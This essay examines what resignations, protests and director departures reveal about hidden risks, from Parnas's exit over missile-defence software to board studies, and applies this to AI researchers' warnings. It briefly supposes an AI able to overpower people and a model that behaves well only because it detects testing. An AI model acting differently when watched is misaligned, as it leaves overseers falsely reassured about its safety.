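A good deal of information never reaches the decision-maker. Some committed opponents may have seen real evidence of a leak, but she can't distinguish them from opponents who haven't. Employees who want the plant to stay open may also have seen evidence, and they keep quiet, hoping she will decide without it. Lohmann adds moderates who are nearly indifferent between the policies and so don't find it worthwhile to protest, whatever they know.

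The mix of protesters can also change during a movement. In *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age*, a study of France's 2018 Yellow Vest protests, Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) argue that social media helps to start a mass movement but also shows radicals how numerous they are. The radicals can then coordinate on violence, which drives moderates away. In Lohmann's terms, the leader should discount the turnout of those who remain. In a later paper, *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action*, Lohmann (1994) modelled protests before a vote and found that they sometimes added noise and led voters to a worse choice than they would have made without the protests.

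Like the plant's employees, AI researchers own shares, enjoy the work and have friends in the industry, which normally keeps them from protesting. When one of them refuses to continue, an outsider has much less reason to discount the refusal as bias than when a lifelong opponent of the technology protests. Some discount is still warranted, because some experts have opposed a technology for years and would refuse whatever they saw. Much of what insiders know also stays hidden from outsiders, because many insiders keep working.

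### David Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was soon nicknamed "Star Wars". In 1985 its managers asked the computer scientist David Parnas to join a panel on the computing that would control the defence in battle. He attended the panel's first meeting, then resigned on June 28 and sent the managers eight short essays explaining why the software could never be trustworthy.

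The panel paid $1,000 a day, according to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). It met for 17 days that summer, so a member who attended every meeting would have earned about $17,000. Parnas thought he was risking much more. He had consulted for the Navy for over a decade, and he recalled in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987) that he had expected to lose all his military contracts at once. He was surprised to keep them, but the strength of the signal depends on the loss he expected, as it does with Kokotajlo's shares at OpenAI.

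Parnas was also hard to dismiss as a committed opponent of defence work. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he wrote that he had never objected to such work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

The argument in the essays starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load usually bends a beam only slightly more, so an engineer can test a few loads and calculate the rest. A program can be in too many states for programmers to test them all, and a small change in the input can produce a completely different result, so they cannot safely infer the untested cases from the tested ones.

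Parnas wrote that, in practice, programmers make software reliable by using it and correcting it. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix programs, and soldiers' trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls of their computer compartments. Programmers could not correct missile defence software this way. The enemy would choose the missiles, decoys and tactics, so programmers could not know exactly what the software had to recognise. Nobody could test it realistically without a nuclear attack, and the attack might last only half an hour, leaving no time for repairs.

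Parnas then considered methods that might have rescued the project. He distrusted the artificial intelligence of the time because its programs followed rules of thumb and failed unpredictably. Only small programs had so far been mathematically proved correct, and the ones he had seen were well under 500 lines long. Even a perfect proof would show only that the program matched its specification, and nobody could write a reliable specification for an unknown attack. He concluded that the system might conceivably work, but that the country could never have good reason to rely on it.

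Almost all of this rested on expertise. The panel's report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), notes that everything the members discussed together was unclassified. Parnas's access added less, but it usefully showed him how people around the programme were thinking. He wrote that several had told him privately they knew nobody could build the software but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. He also complained that no one on the panel had ever built battle-management software, and that all its members stood to profit if the programme continued.

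### Reasons that other people can check

Parnas made his claim much easier to check by publishing his essays in language that non-programmers could follow. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) models a lobbyist who wants a politician to change a policy and claims that voters want the change too. The lobbyist pays to lobby and suffers no penalty for lying, but a lie is wasted effort if the politician checks. A few bluffs succeed because the politician would rather not pay for checking.

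Suppose the politician initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that voters want the change. A wrong decision lowers the politician's payoff by 1, and checking lowers it by 0.2. In equilibrium, a lobbyist whose claim is false lobbies only one time in sixteen, so lobbying raises the politician's belief from 20 to 80 percent before any check. If checking lowers the payoff by 0.4 instead, false claims become more common and belief rises to only 60 percent.

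The size of the lobbyist's sacrifice doesn't affect these figures, as long as successful lobbying is still worthwhile. A larger sacrifice makes the politician check less often, because less checking is enough to deter a bluff. If lobbying costs 30 percent of what success is worth, the politician checks 70 percent of claims. At 60 percent, the politician checks only 40 percent and is fooled twice as often. An audience so impressed by a resignation that it stops looking at the reasons could make the same mistake.

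### The experts who disagreed

Parnas predicted in his resignation letter that the Pentagon would find software experts to disagree with him, and it did. Commander James Offutt, the official he had written to, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming methods would not be reliable enough. But he said that the panel's job was to find new ones and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz, a fellow panel member, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced either way (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*). Others said Parnas had been hasty about a system nobody had yet designed.

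In a letter, John McCarthy (1985) of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against missile defence. He pointed to AT&T's telephone switching program, which he said had worked well from the moment it began operating. That program had 50 million lines of code, while planners expected missile defence to need 6 to 10 million instructions. A draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) from his files adds that no principle of computer science rules out writing ten million correct lines, or a hundred million.

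Size was not central to Parnas's case, however. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories used the telephone comparison at a Senate hearing that December. Parnas replied that people used the telephone network constantly and no enemy was trying to make it fail (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Buchsbaum's better point was that software need not be perfect, since a large system can compensate for errors in its parts.

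The panel reported that same month that the country could develop the technology for adequate software within several years. Its members agreed with Parnas that software faced fixed limits on complexity and reliability, and they called battle management the project's most important problem. They proposed a looser design, in which the parts of the defence depended less on one another, so that engineers could test a small part and infer how the full system would perform. Parnas told the Senate that his objections applied to decentralized designs too.

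The two sides were also judging the system by different standards, so both could have been right. Parnas asked whether the country could trust it enough to stop relying on nuclear retaliation. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they stopped enough warheads to make a Soviet planner unsure of success.

*"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) turns a 1985 MIT debate between Parnas and Seitz into teaching material. In Bowyer's somewhat simplified summary, Parnas argued that nobody could test the system, and Seitz replied that engineers could build it. Bowyer judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas's technical argument.

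In *SDI* (1988), a more thorough review, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment saw a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. The Office also wrote that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification, which undercuts McCarthy's best example. Officials of the missile-defence programme still thought the problems manageable, and pointed out that the military had deployed earlier systems without testing them completely. Parnas was one of the review's outside advisers, so it was not wholly independent of him, but Seitz was an adviser too.

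Nobody ever built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so events never tested the prediction. Outsiders could still learn from the argument that hardly anyone claimed a realistic test was possible before a war, and that the dispute was about whether simulation could replace such a test and how good the defence had to be. For readers who could follow the essays, the resignation mainly served to draw attention to them.

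### Where expert authority runs out

McCarthy's complaint that experts exaggerate the relevance of what they know applies more strongly to warnings about AI than it did to Parnas. Parnas's essays dealt with the reliability of large military programs, the subject of his career. But when he discussed Canada's alliances and the peace movement in the 1987 interview, his expertise gave him no advantage over other well-informed people.

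A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe combines several judgements. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance that companies will build AI able to overpower people, and a 50 percent chance that such a system would try. The researcher may judge these as well as anyone, but the forecast also depends on whether governments, rival systems or security teams would stop it. If the chance that they fail is 10 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 4 percent, and if it is 90 percent, the probability is 36 percent. Skill at building models is little help in estimating that chance. Engineers also find out within days or weeks whether a model works, but they get no similar feedback to improve their forecasts of social collapse.

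Experts can make the same errors even if they have never read the same report, because they trained in the same places and use the same methods. By the end of 1985 other computer scientists had published doubts much like Parnas's, including Herbert Lin of MIT in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (Scientific American, 1985). They had reached their own conclusions, but from the same history of large software projects, so each added less evidence than a fully independent judgment would have.

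Even a small chance of a shared error makes agreement among insiders weaker evidence. Suppose, in the 80 percent example, there is a 10 percent chance that something about the field makes every insider's evidence look alarming whether or not the danger is real. Two alarming readings then raise belief from 20 percent to only 55 percent, instead of 80. If ten insiders are all alarmed, belief should be lower still, at about 33 percent. Ten independent readings that are each right 80 percent of the time would seldom all agree, so perfect agreement suggests a common cause, and the majority would be more convincing with a few dissenters.

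Shared errors can also make insiders too calm about the risk. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, everyone who relies on that test may be wrongly reassured.

Recruitment can fill a company with people who were alarmed before they saw any evidence there. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading AI companies, as Huamani notes, so it presumably attracts people who already worry about AI. Suppose half of a company's researchers were so worried when they joined that they would find any evidence alarming, while the other half read it correctly 80 percent of the time. If an outsider starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, learning that a randomly chosen researcher is alarmed should raise that estimate to only 27 percent.

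Outsiders can correct for this if they know what a person thought before joining. Someone who was relaxed at first but frightened by the time they left has probably learned something, so Clark's words "for the first time" are more informative than the doubt he expressed. Recruitment can also bias a workforce the other way, because people who consider the work intolerably dangerous never apply. The Pentagon's panel probably had this second bias, which makes a resignation from it more surprising and therefore more informative.

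### When lay protest tells more

Ordinary people can know more than experts when the evidence is spread among them. Residents know what the air near a factory smells like, and parents know how a chatbot has affected their children, often before any company has counted the cases. Suppose each of twenty residents has separate evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. If twelve are alarmed and eight are not, belief in the danger should rise from 20 percent to about 56 percent, more than the 50 percent that one insider's much better evidence would justify. The gap would grow with more residents.

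This count assumes that residents honestly report what they have seen. In *Public Protests and Policy Making*, Battaglini (2017) modelled citizens who use petitions and protests to influence a policymaker whose wishes differ from theirs. If each citizen's evidence is too imprecise, the policymaker cannot learn the facts from the petitions and protests, however many people take part and however small the disagreement. If the evidence is precise enough and the disagreement is limited, a large enough population can reveal everything it knows.

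Conversation can help when each person's own evidence is too weak. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, by Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, reports laboratory and online experiments in which sharing information within social groups changed people's decisions to protest and led policymakers to make better choices. People who pool separate observations before they march are therefore quite different from people who have all forwarded the same article, although the two crowds may look the same.

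Protest is also the better guide to what the public wants. An expert may be able to estimate the chance that a technology will cause a disaster, but has no special authority on how large a chance is acceptable in return for better medicine or higher incomes. A hundred thousand marchers reveal much more about the public's answer than one researcher's resignation does, especially if they agree on what they are asking for. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of how protest affects the attention of the US Congress, argues that protests are more likely to influence policy when they have a focused message.

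## Whether insiders' departures predict trouble: evidence from company boards

Parnas's prediction was never tested, and we may not know for years whether the current warnings about AI are right. To find out whether insiders who leave tend to be right, researchers need a setting where thousands of them leave and any trouble follows fairly soon, and company boards come close to meeting both conditions.

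US stock exchanges require most of a listed company's directors to be independent, meaning that they do not work for the company. These directors approve mergers, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and often hear of problems before shareholders do. They get much of their information from the chief executive, so they know less than the managers, but far more than the public. Before each annual meeting, the company sends shareholders a proxy statement naming its directors, so readers can compare two years' statements to see who has left. They can then use court, regulatory and stock exchange records to see what happened to the company afterwards.

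Researchers can use these records to check whether trouble is more common after directors leave. If it is, the departures are informative, whatever the directors felt or said.

### Departures that nobody expected

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 companies from 1999 to 2010 and counted 7,154 departures. Many of these departures were routine. Other things being equal, directors over 69 left at about three times the rate of younger ones, since many boards have a retirement age. Directors who had missed a lot of meetings left at about twice the usual rate.

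An outsider learns nothing from a retirement that was due anyway, so the researchers tried to identify surprise departures. Their simplest measure counts any departure before the age of 70 as a surprise, which covers 56 percent of departures. They also built a statistical model of how long directors usually stay, and counted a departure as a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying another year was above 75 percent. They did not rely on stated reasons, because newspapers seldom report them and directors may want to hide the real ones.

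One version of the model uses only facts about the director, such as age, attendance and other jobs. Another adds facts about the company, including its recent profits and share price, so that a departure does not count as a surprise when shareholders push a director out after a bad year. Each version classes about 30 percent of departures as surprises. The version with company facts is the most useful here because it accounts for much of what the public could already see, which brings it closer to isolating private information.

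The researchers then looked for four kinds of trouble over the next twelve months: earnings restatements because of irregularities, class actions alleging securities fraud, monthly share-price falls far outside the usual range, and acquisition announcements that investors received badly. The table shows their results as approximate rates per 1,000 companies.

| Event within twelve months | Average company | After a surprise departure | Difference |
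|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement because of irregularities | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Class action alleging securities fraud | 38 | 47 | 9 |
| Extreme monthly fall in share price | 138 | 151 | 13 |
| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 188 | 219 | 31 |

After a surprise departure, the risk of a restatement rises by about a quarter, from 1.57 percent to just under 2 percent, and the risk of a fraud lawsuit rises by about 24 percent, from 3.78 to about 4.7 percent. These increases amount to only about four more restatements and nine more lawsuits per 1,000 companies. About 78 percent of companies with a surprise departure still got through the year without any of the four kinds of trouble. Expected departures were not followed by such increases.

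The researchers also found that the stocks of companies with surprise departures, as the model defined them, underperformed those of companies with no departures by 0.26 to 0.40 percentage points a month, or roughly 3 to 5 points over a year. These figures adjust for company size and other traits that affect returns. From the year before the departure to two years after it, operating profit as a share of assets fell about 0.7 percentage points more at these companies than at similar ones. Again, neither result appeared after expected departures.

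A surprise departure is only a weak signal of trouble at a single company. Treating the table's figures as simple frequencies gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for any kind of trouble, compared with 10 in the invented example of insiders who refuse after seeing alarming evidence. An outsider who began with a 20 percent estimate of trouble should raise it to only about 23 percent after a surprise departure.

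Also, roughly 85 percent of the companies that ran into trouble had no surprise departure beforehand. Out of every 1,000 companies, 188 ran into trouble overall. About 131 had a surprise departure in a given year, and at the rate in the table, about 29 of those would run into trouble. That leaves about 159 troubled companies with no surprise departure.

The ratio is probably low because many of the surprise leavers left for harmless reasons that the model could not detect, such as illness or a move abroad. Suppose only one surprise leaver in ten had seen trouble coming, and the other nine were at companies with average prospects. The risk at the tenth director's company would then have to be about 50 percent to produce the average increase of 3.1 percentage points. A shareholder who could identify that director would learn a great deal, but the proxy statement lists only the directors who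 remain.

### Whether the departures caused the trouble

A director may leave because trouble is coming, but losing a good director can also cause trouble. An unexpected vacancy can be hard to fill, and a weakened board may approve a foolish acquisition. If that explains the results, departures still predict trouble, but they are not evidence of what the directors knew.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by studying 124 directors who died in office. A death empties a seat, often without notice, but not because the director expected trouble at the company. If empty seats cause trouble, trouble should also become more common after deaths.

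The researchers estimated that a surprise departure caused by a director's death raises the chance of trouble by 17.3 percentage points. With so few deaths, the estimate was very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −16 and +50. That range includes both zero, the expected effect if directors leave because they anticipate trouble, and 3.1 points, the expected effect if the empty seat caused all of the added trouble. When the researchers used only sudden deaths, the estimate fell to 3.6 points, which was also statistically indistinguishable from zero but very close to the original result of 3.1.

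The researchers also examined some kinds of trouble separately. Directors' deaths did not appear to make restatements or lawsuits more likely, and the estimates pointed slightly the other way. Extreme falls in share price did seem more common after deaths, so the researchers could not rule out that departures cause them. They called their evidence "more consistent" with anticipation of trouble. In a CFA Institute digest also titled *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, Gocek (2017) went further and wrote that the test shows directors leave in anticipation, but the estimates range too widely to support that much confidence.

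Timing is a better argument that directors leave because they anticipate trouble, at least for restatements and lawsuits. A restatement corrects accounts the company has already published, and a fraud suit usually concerns statements made months or years earlier. If either comes within a year of a director's departure, much of the misconduct probably happened while the director was still on the board, and so was not caused by the departure.

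Liu, Huang and Huang, in *More than solely reactive*, studied when directors leave audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts. Using data from 2004 to 2020, they found that audit committee directors at companies with misstatements were more likely to leave than their counterparts at companies that never restated. This was true before the misstatement, while it was occurring, during the investigation and after the announcement. Departures during the misstatement fit the idea that directors sensed something wrong. Departures before it began are harder to interpret, because there was not yet a false figure to discover. The directors may have noticed weak controls or pressure to meet targets, or their leaving may have made the later misstatement easier.

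### The reasons directors give

Since August 2004, American companies have had to report directors' departures promptly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, on Form 8-K. In *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues examined the reasons given for independent directors' resignations. Companies tended to perform poorly both before and after a resignation when the reason was ambiguous or impossible to verify, or when none was given.

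A director who resigns citing "too many commitments" is a cause for mild concern, because outsiders cannot check the excuse and it suits someone with something to hide. Bar-Hava and colleagues argue that directors conceal the truth to protect their shares, business relationships and chances of joining other boards. They also found that well-regarded directors, who have more reputation to lose, were more likely to resign.

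Investors partly see through vague reasons for resigning. Share prices fell when directors gave such reasons, and analysts lowered their forecasts, though good current results softened the reaction. According to the published version, *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* (2021), investors still reacted too little, probably because the reasons sounded benign. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found much the same in 361 departures that companies announced when they had no other important news. Prices fell by about 0.4 to 0.7 percent around surprise departures, yet in the larger sample the shares continued to underperform for a year. Of the roughly 160 directors among the 361 whose departures were a surprise, only two cited a disagreement with management.

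Open disagreement is now even rarer at the largest companies. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings by S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. Of the 3,825 that reported resignations by directors or senior executives, only 4 (about 0.1 percent) disclosed a disagreement with the company. Bar-Hava and colleagues had found a rate of 1.6 percent among independent directors between 2004 and 2012.

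The four filings covered twelve directors. Six left the pipeline company Williams in 2016 after failing to remove its chief executive, and four left the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad in 2017 over unspecified personnel and governance matters. Dominique Mielle left the California utility PG&E in 2020, objecting to how it was carrying out the governor's demands and to its use of a consulting firm. Steven Shulman left the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2022 because it refused to classify him as independent, which kept him out of some board meetings. In Eckstein and Granov's account, none of these filings revealed a hidden fraud or hazard.

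The public also already knew about some of these resignations. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the Williams resignations a day before the filing, and investors had known for weeks that PG&E's directors would be leaving. Resigning in protest probably hurt these people more than leaving quietly would have, but the public learns less from a departure when it already knows about the quarrel.

The 0.1 percent figure covers only disputes that companies disclosed, and nobody knows how many other resignations concealed one. Eckstein and Granov give the example of Dave Morton, who resigned as Tesla's chief accounting officer in 2018 after less than a month. The company's filing mentioned no disagreement, but reports soon afterwards said he felt that executives had ignored his concerns about a plan to take Tesla private. Their other main example, Peter Thiel's departure from Meta's board in 2022,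 is less clear. He had reportedly criticised the company's focus on virtual worlds, but press reports at the time said he was leaving to support political candidates. The sample also leaves out companies that collapsed or dropped out of the index before the researchers collected their data, and disputes may have been more common at those companies.

Directors have good reasons to leave quietly. Two Delaware court decisions in 2013 raised the possibility that a director who resigns from a troubled company could be personally liable for failing in his duties. Other boards may regard a director who protests publicly as a troublemaker, and directors are often reluctant to bring public scrutiny on their colleagues. Many also own shares in the company, which could lose value after a public protest.

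### Self-protection as a signal

The dam engineer might say nothing to the town but sell her house below the wall and move uphill. If she gets a fair price, she gives up nothing and may save her life. Her neighbours should still worry when they find out, because engineers who trust the wall have less reason to move. They do not need to consider whether she is lying, since she has not told them anything.

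Many directors seem to leave to protect their own interests. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite research showing that directors lose other board seats after fraud lawsuits and restatements, although they very rarely pay damages personally. Troubled companies also hold more board meetings, so some directors may leave to avoid the extra work. In a 2009 survey, 26 percent of directors who had resigned or planned to do so cited concerns about personal liability and reputation.

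In the refusal model, such a director's burden *d* is mainly blame. Suppose a board seat is worth 2 to a director, he would lose 8 if a scandal broke while he was on the board, and he has no interest in warning the public, so *v* is zero. He leaves if he thinks the probability of a scandal is above 2/8, or 25 percent. If he puts it at 40 percent, he gives up a seat worth 2 but avoids an expected loss of 3.2, so leaving improves his career prospects by 1.2.

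An engineer might instead give up a job worth 2 because she would feel guilty if the project failed. If her guilt would be as hard to bear as the director's disgrace, she has the same threshold of 25 percent, and her departure reveals just as much about how likely she thinks a disaster is. Although she sacrifices income with no benefit to her career while he protects himself, both departures are informative because single crossing holds for both.

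Resigning to escape disgrace benefits a director only if disgrace was coming, whereas fame or a better salary would be worth having either way. This motive therefore does not push towards pooling, in which directors act the same whether or not they know of trouble. Shareholders can learn from a director's exit even if they know exactly how selfish he is.

However, a director's motive of self-protection limits what outsiders can infer from his departure. His *p* is the probability of a scandal that would damage him personally. If a product will slowly poison customers but nobody will trace the harm to the board, he has no selfish reason to leave. If he does leave, he has little reason to explain why, because an explanation could bring on the scandal he is trying to escape. The engineer who leaves out of guilt may care about harm that nobody would blame her for, and if she wants to prevent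 it, she has a reason to speak.

A revised Chinese securities law created a natural experiment on self-protection. From March 1, 2020, it made penalties 17 times as high for directors of companies that misreport their finances. In *Exodus*, Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022) reasoned that the highest risk of getting caught that directors would accept to keep their seats would fall to one-seventeenth of its previous level. For example, if a seat is worth 1 and the penalty is 2, a director will stay as long as the chance of getting caught is below 50 percent. If the penalty rises to 34, the limit falls to about 3 percent.

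As the researchers predicted, more independent directors resigned, especially from companies more likely to misreport and from those that paid directors less. The companies' books had not suddenly become worse when the law took effect, so this suggests directors already had some idea of the risk and left once it could hurt them more. But the law took effect early in the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have hit the riskier companies harder and distorted the comparison.

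Heavier penalties lead more directors to resign, but they can also make each resignation a weaker sign of trouble. In the example, a director who resigned under the old law must have thought the chance of getting caught was at least 50 percent, while one who resigned under the new law might have thought it was only 4 percent.

Yang's later summary of the same research, *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, reports that share prices fell when directors resigned, and fell more at companies with a higher risk of misreporting. Directors had often voted against proposals involving financial reports before they left, so investors could see specific objections as well as the resignation. The new directors appeared less capable of monitoring the company, consistent with Tabarrok's argument that principled resignations leave institutions to worse people. Two years after the law took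 effect, regulators exempted independent directors from penalties in various circumstances.

Leaving early does not always protect a director's career. Dou (2017), in *Leaving before bad times*, found that directors who left before lawsuits, restatements and similar events went on to lose more board seats than those who stayed throughout, though fewer than those who left afterwards. Leaving early may therefore be the better choice for a director who would have to leave eventually. The comparison with directors who stayed is uncertain because they may have been the ones other companies valued most.

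Open dissent can also help a director's career. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao studied votes on Chinese boards between 2004 and 2012. They found that directors with more at stake in their careers were more likely to dissent, and that dissenters later gained more seats on other boards. Eckstein and Granov expect American directors who resign in protest to suffer for it. Both may be right, since voting against a proposal is milder than resigning and the two countries' markets for directors differ. In either country, an outsider would need to know how other boards treat dissenters before concluding that a director made a sacrifice by protesting.

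### Applying the evidence to AI companies

The board studies support the idea that insiders' departures can reflect private information, even when the insiders give no warning. But the figures from these studies cannot show how much an AI researcher's resignation should raise estimates of the probability of a catastrophe.

The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Fahlenbrach and colleagues needed 11,660 company-years, including 183 with restatements, to detect an increase of 0.4 percentage points. Five leading AI companies observed for five years provide 25 company-years. At the average rate for boards, a researcher would expect 0.4 restatements in that time. A catastrophe that has never happened has no past rate, so nobody can compare how often it follows resignations with how often it occurs without them.

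A director who fears a restatement will also usually turn out to be right or wrong within a year or two, and can use that experience on other boards. Researchers who forecast an AI catastrophe get no such feedback. Even if directors are good at recognising accounting trouble, which many companies have had before, that is weak evidence that researchers can recognise an unprecedented danger.

Resigning also protects AI researchers less than it protects directors, at least against the worst outcomes. A director can avoid a scandal by leaving the board, but a researcher who leaves Anthropic is no safer from human extinction. Fear of extinction can still make someone resign out of guilt, to warn others, or to spend the remaining years differently. Self-protection is a more plausible motive when the danger is a lawsuit, a security breach or a scandal that would follow employees into their next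 jobs. A string of quiet departures from an AI company might therefore be better evidence of that kind of trouble than of a threat to humanity.

Outsiders also lack a good way to tell which departures from AI companies are surprising. Researchers could predict many directors' exits from their ages, but AI researchers are mostly young, and rivals constantly try to recruit them. Vesting dates could help, because people often wait for their shares before leaving. Coxon left two months before his first shares vested, which a model that included vesting dates would probably classify as surprising. A similar departure just after a vesting date would be much less surprising, even with an identical resignation letter.

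A full-time researcher also usually has more to lose by resigning than an independent director. A director's seat is part-time and usually not their only source of income, so a modest risk to their reputation may be enough to make them leave, whereas a researcher may stay despite a much greater worry. An AI researcher's resignation could therefore be more informative than a director's, but outsiders would need AI companies' own records to establish that.

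Researchers could start by counting smaller, more frequent failures, such as security breaches, safety tests that companies promised but never ran, and releases they had to withdraw. They could then check whether these became more common after safety staff left unexpectedly. They would need to record quiet departures as well as publicized ones, and include failures that did not follow a resignation. Departures might also cause some of the failures, since a company that loses its best safety tester may miss the next fault.

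## Whether audiences believe people who pay a price

Investors reacted too little when company directors resigned for vague reasons, even though misjudging a departure could lose them money. Most people have less reason to think hard about an AI researcher's resignation, so they may react much more or much less strongly than the evidence justifies. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people respond to costly signals, though mostly on less alarming subjects, such as solar panels.

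### How actions spread beliefs

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people learn what to believe partly by watching whether others act on their beliefs. Observers are readier to adopt a belief when they see someone do things that would be unattractive to a person who didn't hold it. Henrich called these actions credibility-enhancing displays. In his example, if someone tells you that blue mushrooms are safe to eat, you will believe it more readily after watching them eat one, because a person who doubted it would be risking their life. A researcher who says that AI may kill everyone but keeps building it gives observers no such display to support the warning.

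This resembles costly signaling, but Brusse and colleagues use the example of a church collection to argue that the two theories explain different things. In a signaling account, the collection works like an initiation that deters people who plan to leave soon, so the congregation can safely favour generous donors. The signaling model takes the number of believers as fixed and explains how others can identify them.

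In Henrich's account, onlookers see people give money away and conclude that the donors really expect God to reward them. Some onlookers then come to expect a reward too, which makes giving seem less of a loss, so they also start to give. The model assumes that people find actions more convincing than words, and does not test whether they are wise to.

The two theories can therefore make different predictions about a resignation. If the promise of fame led everyone to resign, a resignation would carry no information, but observers who trust actions more than words would believe the warning anyway. In Henrich's model, once enough people have adopted a burdensome practice and a false belief that justifies it, the whole population can settle on both.

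The model also assumes that people prefer to imitate those who seem successful. A researcher who gives up a fortune by resigning may become more believable but less appealing to imitate, so colleagues could come to share the researcher's fear without wanting to resign themselves.

### Solar panels in Connecticut

The main field evidence comes from *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues, 2018). Between 2012 and 2015, a campaign called Solarize offered Connecticut households a limited-time group discount on solar panels. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador" who promoted the offer. Across 58 towns with 1.4 million residents, ambassadors who installed panels through the campaign recruited 62.8 percent more residents than those who did not.

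The size of the effect is uncertain. In a near-final draft of the same paper, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues analysed 56 towns and put the difference at 38 percent. They estimated that an ambassador's own installation was associated with about 19 more installations in the town, with a plausible range of 4 to 34.

The ambassadors who installed panels were not chosen at random. The keenest volunteers may have been more likely both to buy panels and to campaign hard, and a good local installer could have won over both the ambassador and the neighbours. To address this, the researchers used only the differences in installation that came from whether the ambassador's roof was suitable, since a volunteer with a shaded roof could not install panels, however keen they were. They estimated about 27 extra installations per town, with a plausible range of 10 to 45.

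The roof comparison makes it less likely that enthusiasm explains the result, but it does not show why installing panels helped. Ambassadors with panels could answer practical questions from experience and invite neighbours to see the panels.

The team ran three online experiments, with 1,805 participants, to test whether beliefs were responsible. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador who had either installed panels or chosen not to, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install panels themselves. The average rating was 5.06 if the ambassador had panels and 3.97 if not, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations, which is fairly large for this kind of experiment. Participants also thought the ambassador with panels believed more strongly in their benefits, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for 97 percent of the difference in ratings.

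In the second experiment, 399 people also learned what the ambassador thought in private, through a remark they were told they had overheard. Whether the ambassador had installed panels made a difference of only 0.25 standard deviations. Participants gave an average rating of 4.89 if the ambassador had no panels but privately praised them, and 2.46 if the ambassador had panels but privately doubted their value. Participants largely overlooked the hypocrisy once they knew what the ambassador believed.

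People therefore seem to use someone's actions mainly to work out what that person believes, and the actions add little if they already know. News of Coxon's forfeited shares would probably sway a reader who doubted his motives, as Roša did, more than one who already thought him sincere but mistaken, as Lambert did.

The third experiment tested 1,206 people on four less popular habits: wearing a mask when ill, replacing a grass lawn with more sustainable ground cover, buying carbon offsets for flights, and buying only used goods. People were again more willing to take up a habit if the person promoting it practised it, but the average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, less than half the effect for solar panels.

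Unlike a researcher who resigns and never gets forfeited shares back, most people who buy solar panels start to save money within a few years, so an ambassador who was right about the panels would gain by installing them. An ambassador can also check the electricity bill to see whether the panels work. Participants who trusted the ambassador's belief were therefore relying on someone with relevant experience, and nobody has comparable experience of human extinction.

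*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) examined the opposite case, in which an adviser's conduct conflicts with the advice. People trusted a climate researcher less after reading that the researcher used a lot of energy at home or flew often, and they were less willing to save energy themselves. An AI researcher who gives a warning but keeps the job may lose trust in a similar way, although the overheard remark in the solar experiment suggests that good evidence of private worry could restore much of it.

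### Speakers who argue against their own side

People can also judge a speaker's sincerity by whether the message suits the speaker's interests. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) found that a politician's speech in favour of environmental protection persuaded people more if they thought he had given it to a business audience, since he could not have been trying to please his listeners.

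Each speaker could be believed without losing anything, as long as readers noticed that self-interest was a poor explanation for what he said. Coxon's criticism of OpenAI may gain a little credibility in the same way, because he still owned shares in the company.

Other researchers have studied people who switch sides. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which Dutton found that "maverick" speakers who had abandoned their organisation's position seemed more trustworthy and changed more minds than those who defended it. In a 1975 study of messages against alcohol, Levine and Valle found that people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller.

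A convert may persuade people because changing sides is a sacrifice that shows sincerity, or because the story of the change makes the arguments seem better. In spring 2017, Lyons and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by showing each of 727 American adults one of three excerpts from a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops before deciding that they were safe and useful. In the first excerpt, which lasted 90 seconds, he only argued for the crops. The second was about as long, but he also described what he used to believe and said he had been wrong. The third ran for more than three minutes and added his account of how he changed his mind.

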